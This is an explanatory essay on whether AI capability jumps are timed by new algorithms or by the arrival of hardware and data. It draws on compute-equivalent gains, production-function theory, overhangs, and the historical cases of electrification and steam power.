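# Forecasting AI capability jumps from the timing of hardware, data and new algorithms

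## What a capability jump is, and two explanations of its timing

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems acquire their abilities through training, which requires an algorithm, computing power and data. Most abilities improve at a fairly steady pace, but occasionally one improves much faster. A capability jump is progress on a stated measure that arrives well ahead of what the measure's earlier trend predicted, such as ten years of expected improvement in one year. Governments, companies and safety researchers would like some warning of the next jump, and whether they can get it depends on what determines the timing. One explanation is that a jump follows the discovery of a new algorithm, in which case there may be little to watch beforehand. The other is that the algorithm usually exists already and only hardware or data is missing, in which case the arrival of those inputs might serve as a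 signal.

### The inputs and their units

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the network examples, checks its output and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The algorithm consists of the network's layout (its architecture), the procedure for adjusting the parameters, and any search the finished system performs when it works on a problem.

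Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. For language models, researchers usually estimate it as C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) in the training text. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to calculate how to adjust the parameter. Training a network with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about three and a half days on a single chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Faster chips, more chips and longer runs all raise the total, so training compute depends on budgets as well as hardware.

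The obvious way to measure data is to count tokens (or labelled images, or recorded games), but the count misses quality. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) describes how much quality can vary independently of the count. OpenWebText, a public collection from 2019, held about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, the builders of collections such as UltraFineWeb could start from scrapes of the whole web and train a separate program to pick out the text most likely to improve a model.

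Algorithms have no natural unit at all, and researchers get round this by converting improvements into compute.

### The compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert an improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, C′/C. Here C is the compute used to train a model, and C′ is an estimate of the compute that the unimproved method would have needed to match that model's performance with the improvement added. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, give the example of an innovation that halves the compute needed for a given result, which has a gain of 2.

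A single number can describe the gain from a new method only if the gain is the same for small and large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) drop that assumption and define the gain as a function f(C), where the new method needs compute C/f(C) to match what the old one achieves with C. Suppose the old method needs 10²⁰ FLOP to reach some score and the new one needs 2.5 × 10¹⁹, so f(10²⁰) = 4. If a much higher score takes 10²² FLOP with the old method and 10²¹ with the new one, then f(10²²) = 10. The gain changes with the amount of compute, so the improvement is scale-dependent.

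This happens whenever the two methods benefit at different rates from extra compute. A language model's loss is its average error in predicting the next token, and for many methods the avoidable part of the loss falls as a power of compute. If a is the old method's exponent and b is the new one's, setting the two losses equal gives an f(C) proportional to C^(1 − a/b). The gain is constant if the exponents are equal and keeps growing with compute if b is larger than a. Gundlach and colleagues measured exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, and 0.093 for a modern version of the transformer, the 2017 architecture behind today's language models. With those exponents, each tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the transformer's advantage. In their experiments the gain was 7.9 at a modest level of performance and 29 at a more demanding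 one. The runs were tiny by commercial standards, so applying these results to larger scales is extrapolation.

A compute-equivalent gain applies only to a particular benchmark, older method and scale. It also misses some improvements. FlashAttention, for example, shortens training by using a chip's memory better, but it doesn't change the number of operations, so it doesn't count as a gain on this measure.

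Better data can have a compute-equivalent gain too, since a model trained on well-chosen text may reach a given score with fewer operations. Software progress is the total reduction over time in the compute needed for a given capability, whether it comes from algorithms or data. Much of the literature calls this "algorithmic progress". Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI, who has used that label himself, argued in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that it is probably a misnomer, because data may account for most of the effect. Researchers often multiply the compute-equivalent gain by the actual training compute and call the product effective compute.

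Scale-dependence makes software progress hard to interpret. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) illustrates this with a thought experiment in which every developer switches from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and nobody changes an algorithm again until 2025. Compute keeps growing, and the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with it, say tenfold. A standard statistical estimate would then show a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those seven years, even though no algorithm had improved.

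### Measuring a jump in years

Comparing the sizes of jumps across very different measures requires a common unit. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of historical cases of sudden technological progress, uses years of progress at the previous rate. A discontinuity, in this sense, is a capability jump whose size is given in that unit.

Suppose the best score on a test is 20 points in 2010 and rises by two points every year, reaching 30 in 2015. In 2016 a new system scores 54. At the old rate, that 24-point gain would have taken twelve years instead of one, so the result came eleven years early, and this is the size of the discontinuity. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and a longer one large. It judges separately whether the earlier trend was regular enough for the comparison to mean much.

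The size of the discontinuity depends on how one draws the trend and on the earlier pace of progress. The scores from 2010 to 2015 also fit a curve of about 8% growth a year reasonably well. On that curve, the step from 30 to 54 equals a little over seven years of progress, and the discontinuity shrinks to about six years. If the score had been rising by eight points a year, the same jump would have come only two years early. AI moves fast and has short records, so even a celebrated breakthrough can look small when measured in years of progress. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, was not a discontinuity of more than ten years on its contest's error rate. A jump of two or three years can still matter a great deal to someone who had planned on having that time.

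### New methods or missing inputs

One explanation of when jumps happen is algorithmic novelty, meaning that a jump follows the invention of a new method. The argument is that hardware gets cheaper gradually, so it does not easily explain a sudden jump, whereas a new method arrives at a particular time. Some famous results also needed only modest equipment. Ilya Sutskever, who worked on AlexNet and later co-founded OpenAI, pointed out in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that AlexNet needed two graphics processors (GPUs) and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. If many laboratories could get that much hardware, this suggests that the idea was what they lacked. But Sutskever says that in the 1990s people had good ideas and lacked the computers to show that they worked. He thinks computers are now large enough for ideas to be the constraint again.

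The rival explanation is that the method was already known, at least in outline, and the jump came when a complementary input became available. Such an input is something the method needs to work well, such as hardware, data or supporting tools. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is the best-known statement of the hardware version. Sutton argues that over 70 years of AI research, researchers repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs, made some quick progress and stalled. General methods, above all search and learning, then overtook those programs once enough computation was available. For example, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search with special hardware, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. *Datasets Over Algorithms* (Wissner-Gross, 2016) makes the same case for data. It reports that, across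 a set of well-known advances, the key algorithm was on average about eighteen years old at the time of the advance, while the key dataset was less than three years old.

This disagreement stems from another about how hard good algorithms are to find. Byrnes distinguishes two schools. One holds that people who work on a machine-learning problem soon get close to the best that their data and hardware allow, unless the paradigm changes. The other holds that many improvements remain undiscovered, together worth orders of magnitude, and that finding them takes thousands of person-years. If the first school is right, hardware may determine even when a new method is invented. Byrnes's example is the "Chinchilla" correction of 2022, which changed how developers divide compute between a larger model and more text. The earlier mistake wasted little compute while training runs were small, and exposing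 it took a series of expensive runs. He guesses that researchers found the correction soon after it began to matter. The correction could therefore be accurately classified under either new methods or new hardware.

Even so, the two explanations lead to different testable predictions. If new methods determine when jumps happen, enough hardware and data should have existed for some time before the method was invented, and the jump should follow soon after its invention. If complementary inputs determine the timing, the method should already be old when the jump comes, and it should fail when someone reruns it on the hardware or data from the year it was invented.

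### Necessity, contribution and prediction

People arguing about what "caused" a jump tend to conflate three questions. The first is necessity, or whether the jump would have happened at that date without a given input. The second is contribution, or how much of the gain the input supplied. The third is prediction, or which input's arrival best predicts when the jump will come. The most important input can differ from one question to the next, as an invented case shows.

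Suppose speech recognition becomes good enough for everyday use when effective compute reaches 30,000 times that of the old system. Three inputs become available in different years, and for simplicity, none of them changes after that.

| Input | Available from | Gain over the old system | Combined gain without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New training method | 1992 | 20× | 3,000× |
| Affordable fast chips | 2005 | 1,000× | 60× |
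| Large set of recordings | 2012 | 3× | 20,000× |

Together the three give a gain of 60,000×, and the jump comes in 2013. All three were necessary, because removing any one leaves the total below 30,000×. The chips contributed most, about 63% of the gain when measured on a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplied gains into a sum. The recordings contributed least, about 10%, but their release is the event that would have given an observer reason to expect a jump soon. The method had already been in print for 21 years.

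Hardware keeps improving, and with chips 50% faster the system would have crossed the line without the recordings. An input is therefore necessary only at a particular date and given the state of the other inputs. A single example also can't show whether new datasets are useful for predicting jumps, because that requires counting the datasets that led to no jump.

Work on language models shows how an advance's measured contribution can differ from its necessity. Patel and Han trained models on combinations of public recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, with budgets of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Moving from the oldest data to the newest gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for moving from the oldest recipe to the newest. They warn against concluding that work on the models was unimportant. In their view, its main value was to make much larger amounts of compute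 usable, since big training runs are prone to numerical breakdown and run out of memory. Experiments with small models measure little of this benefit, even though it was necessary at the frontier.

Sometimes the credit for a jump cannot be divided between algorithms and data. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. A model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, called the technique's success with language models a clear algorithmic breakthrough and also substantially a data breakthrough, because models trained on better data had become good enough to earn some reward from the start. Any percentage split between the two is a convention, because the gain largely disappears without either one.

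The evidence on timing comes from economic theory, the history of earlier technologies, surveys of past jumps, the dates of algorithms and datasets, case histories, statistical studies, training experiments and the record of past forecasts. Theory can explain why the last missing input would set the date of a jump, but it can't identify which input was last in a given year. Histories supply the dates, but they can't show whether a jump would have happened when it did with slower chips, and writers tend to choose cases that ended in success. Statistical studies and experiments are better for measuring how much each input contributed. However, the statistical studies depend on assumptions about how compute, data and methods combine, and the experiments mostly use small models. Even if an input accounts for a large share of the gain, its arrival may not predict the date of the jump. Past forecasts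 test prediction directly, but few people have made dated forecasts from hardware or data, and a forecast can come true for the wrong reason.

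## Theory: why the last missing input sets the date

Economists use production functions to calculate output from the amounts of each input. The simplest one that fits the missing-input explanation is Q = min(A, H, D), where Q is capability, A is the algorithm, H is hardware and D is data. Each input is measured in multiples of the amount a target capability requires, so a system reaches the target when Q = 1. The value of A is how much hardware and data the algorithm can use effectively. It is 0 before anyone has invented the algorithm, and 4 if the algorithm can use up to four times the minimum.

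Economists say inputs are used in fixed proportions when none can substitute for another. If each input is measured as a fraction of the amount the target requires, the scarcest input determines capability, and more of the others adds nothing. The system therefore reaches its target in the year the last input reaches 1.

### An example with three dates

Suppose someone publishes a usable method in year 0, hardware becomes sufficient in year 14, and someone releases the right dataset in year 18. The breakthrough comes in year 18, so the lag from each input to the breakthrough is 18 years for the method, 4 for the hardware and 0 for the dataset. Inventing the method ten years sooner would only have lengthened its lag to 28 years. Releasing the dataset three years sooner would have brought the breakthrough forward to year 15. Releasing it six years sooner would have gained only four years, because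 hardware would not have been sufficient until year 14. The dataset sets the date, but its release gives no advance notice, so an observer would have to know that someone was building it.

Strict requirements of this kind can hide an input's value for a long time. In *Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation*, Fink, Reeves and colleagues (2016) studied 56,498 recipes that draw on 381 ingredients, assuming that a cook needs every ingredient in a recipe to make it. A kitchen with a third of the ingredients could make only 597 of the recipes, about 1%. A random third of the ingredients includes any particular one with probability 1/3, but it includes all s ingredients of a recipe with a probability of only about (1/3)^s. Most uses of an ingredient therefore appear late, when the kitchen is well stocked. Fink and colleagues argue that much apparent luck in innovation is the "delayed fruition"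 of components that depended on others. However, their model assumes that nothing can replace a missing component, and the whole argument about dates depends on that assumption.

### When one input can replace another

In practice, a developer who is short of data may get somewhere with a larger model, and a crude method may work if it has enough hardware. The constant-elasticity production function allows for this:

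Q = (a₁A^r + a₂H^r + a₃D^r)^(1/r)

The weights a₁, a₂ and a₃ add up to 1, and r determines how easily the inputs replace one another. Economists usually convert r into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − r). If one input's price rises by 1% relative to another's, a cost-minimising buyer will use about σ% less of it relative to the other. As r falls towards minus infinity, σ approaches 0 and the inputs must be used in fixed proportions. At r = 0, σ is 1 and the formula takes the Cobb-Douglas form, in which the inputs are each raised to the power of their weight and multiplied together. At r = 1, the formula is a weighted sum and the inputs are perfect substitutes.

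If the method and the hardware improve without limit while the data stays fixed, whether Q has a ceiling depends on whether σ is below or above 1. When σ is below 1, r is negative, so A^r and H^r shrink to zero and Q approaches a ceiling of a₃^(1/r) × D. With equal weights and r = −1, the ceiling is three times D. When σ is above 1, r is positive and Q has no ceiling, so it can grow even with no data.

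The same three dates illustrate the effect on a jump if the weights are equal, hardware doubles every two years throughout, and the method can exploit four times the minimum. Until year 18, the available data is a quarter of what the target requires under fixed proportions. The new dataset then raises it to four times the requirement. Hardware has also reached four times its requirement by then, so Q is 4 in every row after the release.

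| Elasticity σ | Year Q reaches 1 | Q just before the dataset | Increase on its release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 18 | 0.25 | 16× |
| 0.5 | 18 | 0.67 | 6× |
| 1 | 14 | 1.59 | 2.5× |
| 2 | 10 | 2.25 | 1.8× |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 0 | 2.75 | 1.5× |

When substitutability is low, the system reaches the target only when the dataset arrives, and its capability then jumps by a large amount. At σ = 1 or 2, hardware growth is enough to pass the target before the dataset exists, and with perfect substitutes the method alone is enough. All five cases have the same history of inputs, so identifying the binding input requires some idea of the elasticity as well as the dates.

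*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) uses the Chinchilla scaling law to derive σ, the elasticity of substitution between model size and training data. The law gives the avoidable part of a model's loss as a/n^α + b/d^β, where n is the number of parameters, d is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. If quality is the inverse of this loss and the two exponents are equal, σ is 1/(1 + α). Averaging the published exponents gives a σ of about 0.76, which makes model size and data mild complements. If the two terms start out equal, an infinitely large model would halve the avoidable loss, about as much as a ninefold increase in both parameters and tokens would. A shortage of ordinary text therefore slows progress well before it stops it. The estimate is weak evidence about a missing kind of data, such as labelled images in a field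 that has none, where the elasticity could be far lower.

Other evidence suggests that inputs can substitute for one another more smoothly. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) fits five decades of AI research output with a Cobb-Douglas function of computing resources and labour, in which the exponent on computing is 0.2. Under this function, doubling computing resources would raise output by about 15%, and no single shortage would cap output. But the fit aggregates many projects. If some lack hardware and others lack people, total output can respond smoothly to both inputs even though each project needs them in nearly fixed proportions. The fit is therefore better evidence about the field's average pace than about the date of any one advance.

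### Overhangs and the size of a jump

In the fixed-proportions case, capability rose to 4 in year 18, though the target was only 1. The extra came from the hardware, which had doubled twice since year 14 while the dataset was missing. An unused surplus like this is called an overhang, and it determines the size of the jump as long as the other inputs are large enough to use it. A dataset of only the minimum size would have left capability at 1 and most of the hardware's capacity unused.

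The surplus hardware also makes the jump larger when measured in years. Suppose growth in older datasets had doubled capability every four years until it reached a quarter of the target. A rise from 0.25 to 4 is four doublings, or 16 years of progress at the old rate. Without the surplus, capability would have risen only to 1, which is two doublings, or 8 years.

A hardware overhang is computing power that has built up while a method or dataset was missing. A data overhang is text, images or recordings that nobody yet has the method or hardware to use. An algorithm overhang is a set of known methods that work poorly because they lack hardware or data.

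Other writers use the first term slightly differently. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines it as a situation in which there is enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time someone develops the software. The first such system would then quickly be followed by many more. If the software came first, the early systems would be expensive and rare. That definition is about the number of copies, whereas the example above is about how capable a newly trained system is. The two are related because, as *Measuring hardware overhang* points out, creating a neural network takes orders of magnitude more computing than running it.

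*Computing Overhang*, a wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong, uses a production-planning problem as an illustration. Computers solved it 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988, with a factor of about 1,000 from hardware and 43,000 from algorithms. Steady doubling every year for 15 years would produce nearly the same algorithmic gain, so its size alone is not evidence that a surplus built up or was suddenly released.

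An algorithm overhang can make new hardware unusually valuable. Estimates of software progress usually assume that capability is algorithmic efficiency times training compute, or Q = A × T. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with an extreme alternative, Q = min(A, T) × T, where better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them. Suppose A and T are both 10, so Q is 100 under both formulas. Raising A to 1,000 lifts Q to 10,000 under the first formula but leaves it at 100 under the second. If T then rises from 10 to 100, Q under the second formula rises a hundredfold to 10,000, because the added compute also makes use of some of the previously unused algorithmic improvement. Once T reaches 1,000, matching A, ten times the compute gives only ten times the capability.

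Cunningham and colleagues offer the second formula as a limiting case, prompted by the scale-dependence that Gundlach and colleagues measured. They also give a reason why algorithm overhangs might stay small. Researchers who lack the compute to build superintelligence have little incentive to look for designs that would lead to it, and couldn't confirm that those designs worked.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* similarly objects that hardware overhangs require AI researchers to "leave money on the table", since a promising project would already be using about as much hardware as it could get. Hao and Merrill prove a version of this for a profit-maximising company under fixed proportions. If the company's model is too large for its data, it can shrink the model, keep the same quality and save money, so it never chooses a surplus of model size or data.

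This rules out waste, but an overhang can exist without waste. When Hao and Merrill cap the available data, the best model size depends on the cap and no longer on the price of computing, so cheaper chips only reduce the cost of training. The company owns no idle machines, but it could afford a much larger training run as soon as the cap lifts. Chips that other industries have bought for their own use can also provide a surplus without waste. The objection is stronger when AI developers can already buy and use the surplus input, because they would have used it up along the way.

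### When the missing input is a method

The three inputs play the same role in the production function, so it gives no reason to expect the method to come first. If the hardware in the example had instead arrived in year 0, the dataset in year 14 and the method in year 18, algorithmic novelty would be the right explanation. The jump could be just as large, since the hardware would have had even longer to accumulate.

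Some people expect the most important advances to follow this order. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes the argument that general intelligence may resemble a machine that becomes far more powerful "once the last gear is added", an analogy based on the large gap in ability between humans and chimpanzees. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests long-term memory and continuous learning as possible missing pieces that a laboratory might work out. In *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, a reading group's discussion of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, one participant replies that a late key insight is conceivable but seems rare on a large scale, and that one could make the same argument about any project. Estimating how often it happens requires the historical record.

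A method may arrive late because the hardware it needed was not yet available, as in Byrnes's Chinchilla example. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate how far researchers' work can replace computing in AI research. When they measured computing in raw operations, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, so researchers could readily make up for a shortage of computing. When they measured it by the number of experiments close in size to the largest models, the estimate was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, so extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without more experiments.

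The results diverge because operations became cheaper relative to salaries while full-sized experiments became more expensive. The data are also weak. Lacking better figures, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, which fixes the number of full-sized experiments. The study leaves open whether new methods have to wait for hardware.

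### Inputs that respond to expected use

So far we have treated the three dates as independent, but people often build one input because the others make it worth having. In the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model, named after the part whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, production is a series of steps, and one failed step ruins the product. David Autor, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), notes that making any step more reliable therefore raises the value of improving all the others.

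With σ = 0.5, data overtakes hardware as the more valuable investment in about year 10. In year 8, when hardware is at an eighth of its requirement, 1% more hardware would raise capability by 0.65%, and 1% more data would raise it by 0.33%. By year 18, just before the new dataset, the figures are 0.06% and 0.89%. If a team notices this change and spends several years assembling a dataset, the dataset's release in year 18 is partly a result of the earlier growth in hardware. If that team had given up, another would have had the same incentive to try, and the breakthrough might have come only a little later.

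The dates when inputs arrive are also linked through money. Cunningham and colleagues include loops in which more capable AI raises a company's revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make the next system more capable. Success with a method can therefore lead to the arrival of the inputs that complement it. Companies also choose their staff and computing together, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this simultaneity may bias their estimates.

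This dependence is a smaller problem for forecasting than for assigning credit. A costly new dataset may be a sign that well-informed people expect a method to work, so it can help predict a jump without causing it. But releasing more datasets would not necessarily bring more jumps at the same rate, because the datasets in the historical record were mostly not random additions. People often chose to build them when the other inputs were nearly ready.

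### Sudden results from gradual inputs

A jump can happen without any input arriving suddenly. In the example, hardware passed its requirement in year 14 through steady doubling. If the dataset had already existed, the system would have reached its target then. Whether progress looks abrupt in such a case depends on the task.

Tasks with many steps are an example. If each of seven steps succeeds independently half the time, the whole task succeeds in 0.8% of attempts. At 70% per step it succeeds in 8%, and at 90% in 48%. Son, Ko and Choi (2025), in *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage*, found a similar pattern in 20 language models answering questions about Korean dates and ages, some of which took up to seven steps. Models with less training compute solved almost nothing, and scores then rose sharply as compute increased. Yet a straight line fitted to the weaker models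 correctly predicted how the stronger ones would do on every step except the last, which in one half of the test was simple division. Son and colleagues suspect that accumulated errors caused the jump, but the evidence is suggestive at best because each half of the test had only 50 questions.

All-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain every sudden jump. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model's loss on a task generally improves smoothly even where its accuracy leaps. But a few tasks, including modular arithmetic and writing words in the phonetic alphabet, showed sharp jumps even when the scoring gave partial credit. One possible reason is that models learn some skills all at once. *Position* (2025) describes a simplified model in which a network learns a skill if and only if the training set contains an example of it and the network has room for it.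 This is a fixed-proportions rule for a single skill. If the frequency of skills in the data follows a power law, the many small jumps add up to a smooth curve, so average performance can improve steadily while performance on a particular task jumps.

Thresholds also mean that two tasks relying on the same inputs can become feasible at very different times. Suppose gradual hardware growth raises accuracy on each step by five percentage points a year. A system that correctly answers half of all one-step questions would need about eight more years to correctly answer half of all seven-step questions, even with no new method, chip or dataset.

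## Economic history: steam, electricity and computers

Steam engines, electric motors and computers all took decades to raise productivity noticeably. Economists often attribute these delays to a lack of complements, such as better boilers, cheap power or redesigned factories. Their evidence is about the output of industries and countries, so it is only indirectly relevant to the abilities of AI systems. But it includes countries that obtained the same input at different dates, and comparing them helps to check whether that input mattered.

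### What makes a technology general-purpose

Economists call such inventions general-purpose technologies. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies*, identify three features that distinguish them. First, many industries use them, because they perform a basic function that much production needs. Steam engines and electric motors provided continuous rotary motion, and electronic circuits perform binary logic. Second, they keep improving. A kilobit of computer memory cost over four dollars in the early 1970s and less than a cent by about 1990. Third, progress in the technology makes research in the industries that use it more valuable, and vice versa, a relationship called innovational complementarities.

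Suppose computer makers choose a technology level T, given the quality z of the chips they can buy. They earn π(z, T) and pay research costs C(T). Complementarity means that ∂²π/∂z∂T > 0, so a small improvement in T raises earnings more when z is higher. Better chips therefore lead computer makers to do more research. Their better computers increase the demand for chips, so the chipmaker does more research too.

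In an invented example, the computer makers' best choice is T = 1 + z/2 and the chipmaker's best choice of chip quality is z = 1 + T/2, so both settle at 2. A discovery then adds 1 to z. Computer makers respond by raising T by 0.5, which leads the chipmaker to raise z by another 0.25. Computer makers then raise T by another 0.125, and the responses continue to shrink until z has risen by a total of 1.33 and T by 0.67.

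Each side pays the full cost of its own research but receives only part of the benefit. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg argue that if the two sides merely buy from and sell to each other, both will innovate "too little, too late". A large and demanding customer can start innovation on both sides, and they suggest that American military purchases may have done this for microelectronics in the 1950s and 1960s.

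Poor forecasting slows both sides further. In a dynamic version of the model, the two sides take turns releasing a new generation of their technology. A computer maker that knows nothing about the next chip has to plan as if the current one will stay, so it aims low, which gives the chipmaker less reason to build a much better chip. Each side weights its future earnings by a discount factor between 0 and 1, and Bresnahan and Trajtenberg treat a low factor as a stand-in for difficulty in forecasting the other side. A lower factor makes each improvement smaller and reduces the levels at which both technologies settle.

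Good forecasts also save time. In the early 1990s, computer makers knew that Intel's 586 chip was due in late 1992, with about two million transistors and at least twice the performance of the 486. They could do some of their design work in advance but needed the chip for the rest. If a new computer takes two years to develop and half the work can be done in advance, the computer can be ready one year after the chip's release instead of two.

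### Growth that waits for compatible inputs

*A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* (Helpman and Trajtenberg, 1998) models why a new technology might not raise productivity at first, or might even reduce it. In the model, each new general-purpose technology prompts investment in complementary inputs. Output and productivity grow slowly or fall until enough of these inputs exist, and then growth picks up.

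Suppose, for simplicity, that an old technology produces an output of 100 and a new one would produce 10 for each compatible component. Developing one component a year takes 5% of the workforce, so output drops to 95. It stays there for ten years because the old technology is at least as good until the eleventh component arrives. That component raises output to 104.5, and each later one adds another 9.5. Growth starts abruptly even though the components arrive at a steady rate. As with fixed proportions, the early inputs bring no benefit until the others are in place.

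In *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, Helpman and Trajtenberg model industries that adopt a new technology at different times. Each adoption produces its own cycle of slow and then fast growth, and growth becomes sustained only at the end of the sequence. The transistor, for instance, was used first in hearing aids, then in radios, and later in television sets and computers. An early success in one industry may therefore be little help in predicting when the technology will matter to the others. Helpman and Trajtenberg cite electrification, the case economic historians have documented best, as possible support for the two phases of slow and fast growth.

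### Electric motors in American factories

The first public power stations opened in 1881 and 1882, but around 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the horsepower in American factories. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) reports that electricity's share was just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. Its main measure of productivity is total factor productivity, which is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital. In manufacturing, this grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

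In a steam-powered factory, a central engine turned long shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Machines had to stand where the belts could reach them, grouped by how much power they needed. When owners first bought electric motors, many used "group drive", in which one motor turned a shorter shaft that ran several machines. They often added the motors to their existing equipment, so the factory's layout stayed much the same.

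The later system, "unit drive", gave each machine its own motor. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials moved through the plant faster and more reliably. Buildings no longer had to support heavy overhead shafts, so they could be lighter and have a single storey. Workers could alter one department without shutting down the whole plant. But a factory needed a new building to get all these benefits, and scrapping one that still worked was seldom profitable.

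Electricity was also expensive. Utilities' prices fell substantially in real terms only after 1914–17, as companies built large central stations and extended their transmission lines. This expansion also required political change. State regulation freed utilities from the control of individual towns, and holding companies could then raise money for regional networks.

Electricity's share of factory power rose from under 5% to about half by 1919, yet productivity grew by only 0.2% a year between 1909 and 1919. This is easier to explain if the gains came from redesigning factories around electric motors rather than from the motors themselves. However, David and Wright think the First World War may also have delayed the new factories, which would have left more catching up for the 1920s.

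The surge was widespread. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups between the 1910s and the 1920s, and the exception, transportation equipment, had done unusually well in the earlier decade. Capital per unit of output rose in all 17 major groups between 1899 and 1909 but fell in 15 of them in the 1920s. David and Wright also found that capital productivity rose more in industries that electrified more of their power, and that this correlation strengthened over the decade. The breadth of the surge points to a common cause. The correlation is weaker evidence that the cause was electricity, because building many new plants would probably have given an industry both more motors and better layouts.

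David and Wright argue that the exceptional growth of the 1920s needed a change in the labor market as well as new technology. European immigration had averaged more than a million people a year in the decade before 1914, but war and then legislation ended it. After 1920, hourly industrial wages were 50–70% higher relative to prices than ten years earlier. Employers raised their hiring standards and kept workers for longer, which suited the new plants because a careless worker could disrupt the whole flow of production.

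### The same technology in Britain and Japan

David and Wright's comparison with two other countries strengthens the case for electricity's role. The table shows annual growth in total factor productivity in manufacturing.

| Country | Earlier period | Surge | Later period |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.2% (1909–19) | 5.3% (1919–29) | just under 2% (1929–37) |
| Japan | 2.2% (1908–20) | 4.3% (1920–30) | 2.2% (1930–38) |
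| Britain | 0.6% (1873–1913) | 1.9% (1924–37) | – |

Britain electrified late because many small, local companies supplied its electricity. Parliament created the Central Electricity Board in 1926, and most of the national grid was built between 1929 and 1933. Manufacturing productivity grew faster in 1929–37 than in 1924–29. By the end of the 1930s, electric power was about as widespread in British manufacturing as in American manufacturing. British firms could copy a method that already worked abroad, so the timing of this growth fits the arrival of cheap power much better than the invention of the motor. Still, an overvalued pound and the loss of export markets had hurt British industry in the 1920s, so electricity may not account for the whole improvement.

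The size of the productivity surge also depended on more than electricity. Real labour costs rose by about 4.5% a year in both Britain and the United States between 1913 and 1924, but productivity accelerated far more in the United States. David and Wright suggest that American firms had more experience coping with high wages and American high schools produced workers who could easily learn new routines.

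Japan had less old equipment to replace. Many small workshops had never used steam, and small electric motors let them mechanise for the first time. By 1930 the switch to electric power was more complete in Japan than in the United States, although Japan had borrowed the technology. However, the Japanese surge depends on the estimates used. The figures in the table come from the economist Ryoshin Minami, whereas an older series shows slower growth in the 1920s than in the years before and after.

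### Steam after Watt

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, and steam then took about twice as long as electricity to have its main effect. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated that effect by adding two contributions to the growth of British labour productivity: the growth of steam capital per worker, weighted by that capital's share of national income, and the saving from cheaper or better steam technology. For example, the annual cost of a horsepower of steam fell from £7.9 in 1870 to £4.0 in 1910, at 1900 prices. With 9.66 million horsepower in use, the saving was about £37.7 million, or 1.84% of GDP, which is about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year over the 40 years.

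| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Crafts puts the lag at about 80 years in this working paper and at about 100 in the published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (2004). These figures roughly match the start and end of the peak period, 1850–70. But most of that peak came from railways, which had their greatest effect within 40 years of the first major line opening in 1830. Stationary engines contributed most after 1870. A single lag for "steam" therefore averages over applications with very different histories.

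The early engines were too expensive for most purposes. Steam did not match water power in Britain until 1830, when a horsepower of steam still cost a textile mill as much as it had in 1800. Engineers later learned that high pressure saved fuel. The same work took 30 pounds of coal with the engines before Watt's, 12.5 with his, 5 with the high-pressure engines of the mid-19th century and 2 with those of the early 20th.

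Arthur Woolf pioneered high-pressure engines in Cornwall in the early 1800s. Cornish tin mines used them because coal was very expensive there, but the engines made economic sense for textile mills only after the Lancashire boiler was invented in the early 1840s. The lag to the start of the peak period is less than ten years when counted from the boiler instead of Watt's patent.

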